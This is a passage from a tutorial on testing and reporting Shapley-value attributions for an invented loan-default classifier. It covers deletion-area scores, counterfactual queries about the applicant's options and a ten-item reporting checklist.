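A random ranking gets an average deletion area of 0.60 over all 24 possible orders, and lower is better. The original ranking gets 0.63, averaged over the ways of ordering its three tied features. This is worse than chance, so the ranking shouldn't go into a report. The order from the Shapley values gets 0.36. This test can't show where income belongs in the ranking, because the value it substitutes for income is the same as the applicant's actual income.

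The final test is to query the model with the changes that matter to the applicant. If the collections entry is a clerical error, correcting it leaves the risk at 0.953, and the lender would still refuse the loan. If the missed payments were also gone from the record, the risk would be 0.269 and the lender would approve it. A longer credit history would lower the risk only to 0.881. With all other entries unchanged, the applicant would need an income of about $127,000 to be approved. An explanation fails this test if following it would not produce the expected result. An applicant who followed advice based on the first ranking would have waited years for a longer credit history and then been refused again.

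This procedure is meant to catch unintentional errors. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can deliberately build a classifier so that explanations like these are misleading.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey end their July 2026 survey with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table applies it to the invented loan classifier.

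| Item | Entry for the loan example |
|---|---|
| Model, training and output | invented formula, no training; probability of default for one applicant |
| Features and display | four columns, scored separately; signed scores, not rescaled |
| Baseline | no missed payments, no collections, long history, $50,000 |
| Meaning of removal | fixed replacement, other columns unchanged |
| Coalitions | all 16 |
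| Axioms | efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| Approximation and randomness | exact; identical calls give identical outputs |
| Sanity check | unused column scores zero; no test with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | deletion area 0.36, random 0.60; same order if income is $2,000 higher or lower |
| Known failure modes | two redundant columns; income equals its replacement |

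Sarpong and Commey's sanity check is stricter than a test with an unused column. It requires recomputing the scores after randomising the model's weights or retraining the model on shuffled labels. If the scores hardly change, they don't depend on what the model has learned. An outsider with only query access can do neither, and should say so in the report.

Their own example is a credit model with 14 columns, and its report fits in one paragraph. The report gives the 0.71 correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio, which affects how to read both scores. It also states that the computation is exact, with no sampling error, but this is true only for the 1,000 reference records they used. Another 1,000 records would give slightly different scores, so the report should state how much the scores vary between samples.

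The checklist has no separate entries for the user's question, joint removals or counterfactual queries, the three things that corrected the loan example. All three are worth adding, along with the raw probabilities before and after each removal. Readers can then convert the scores to log-odds and check which removals move the probability across the cutoff.
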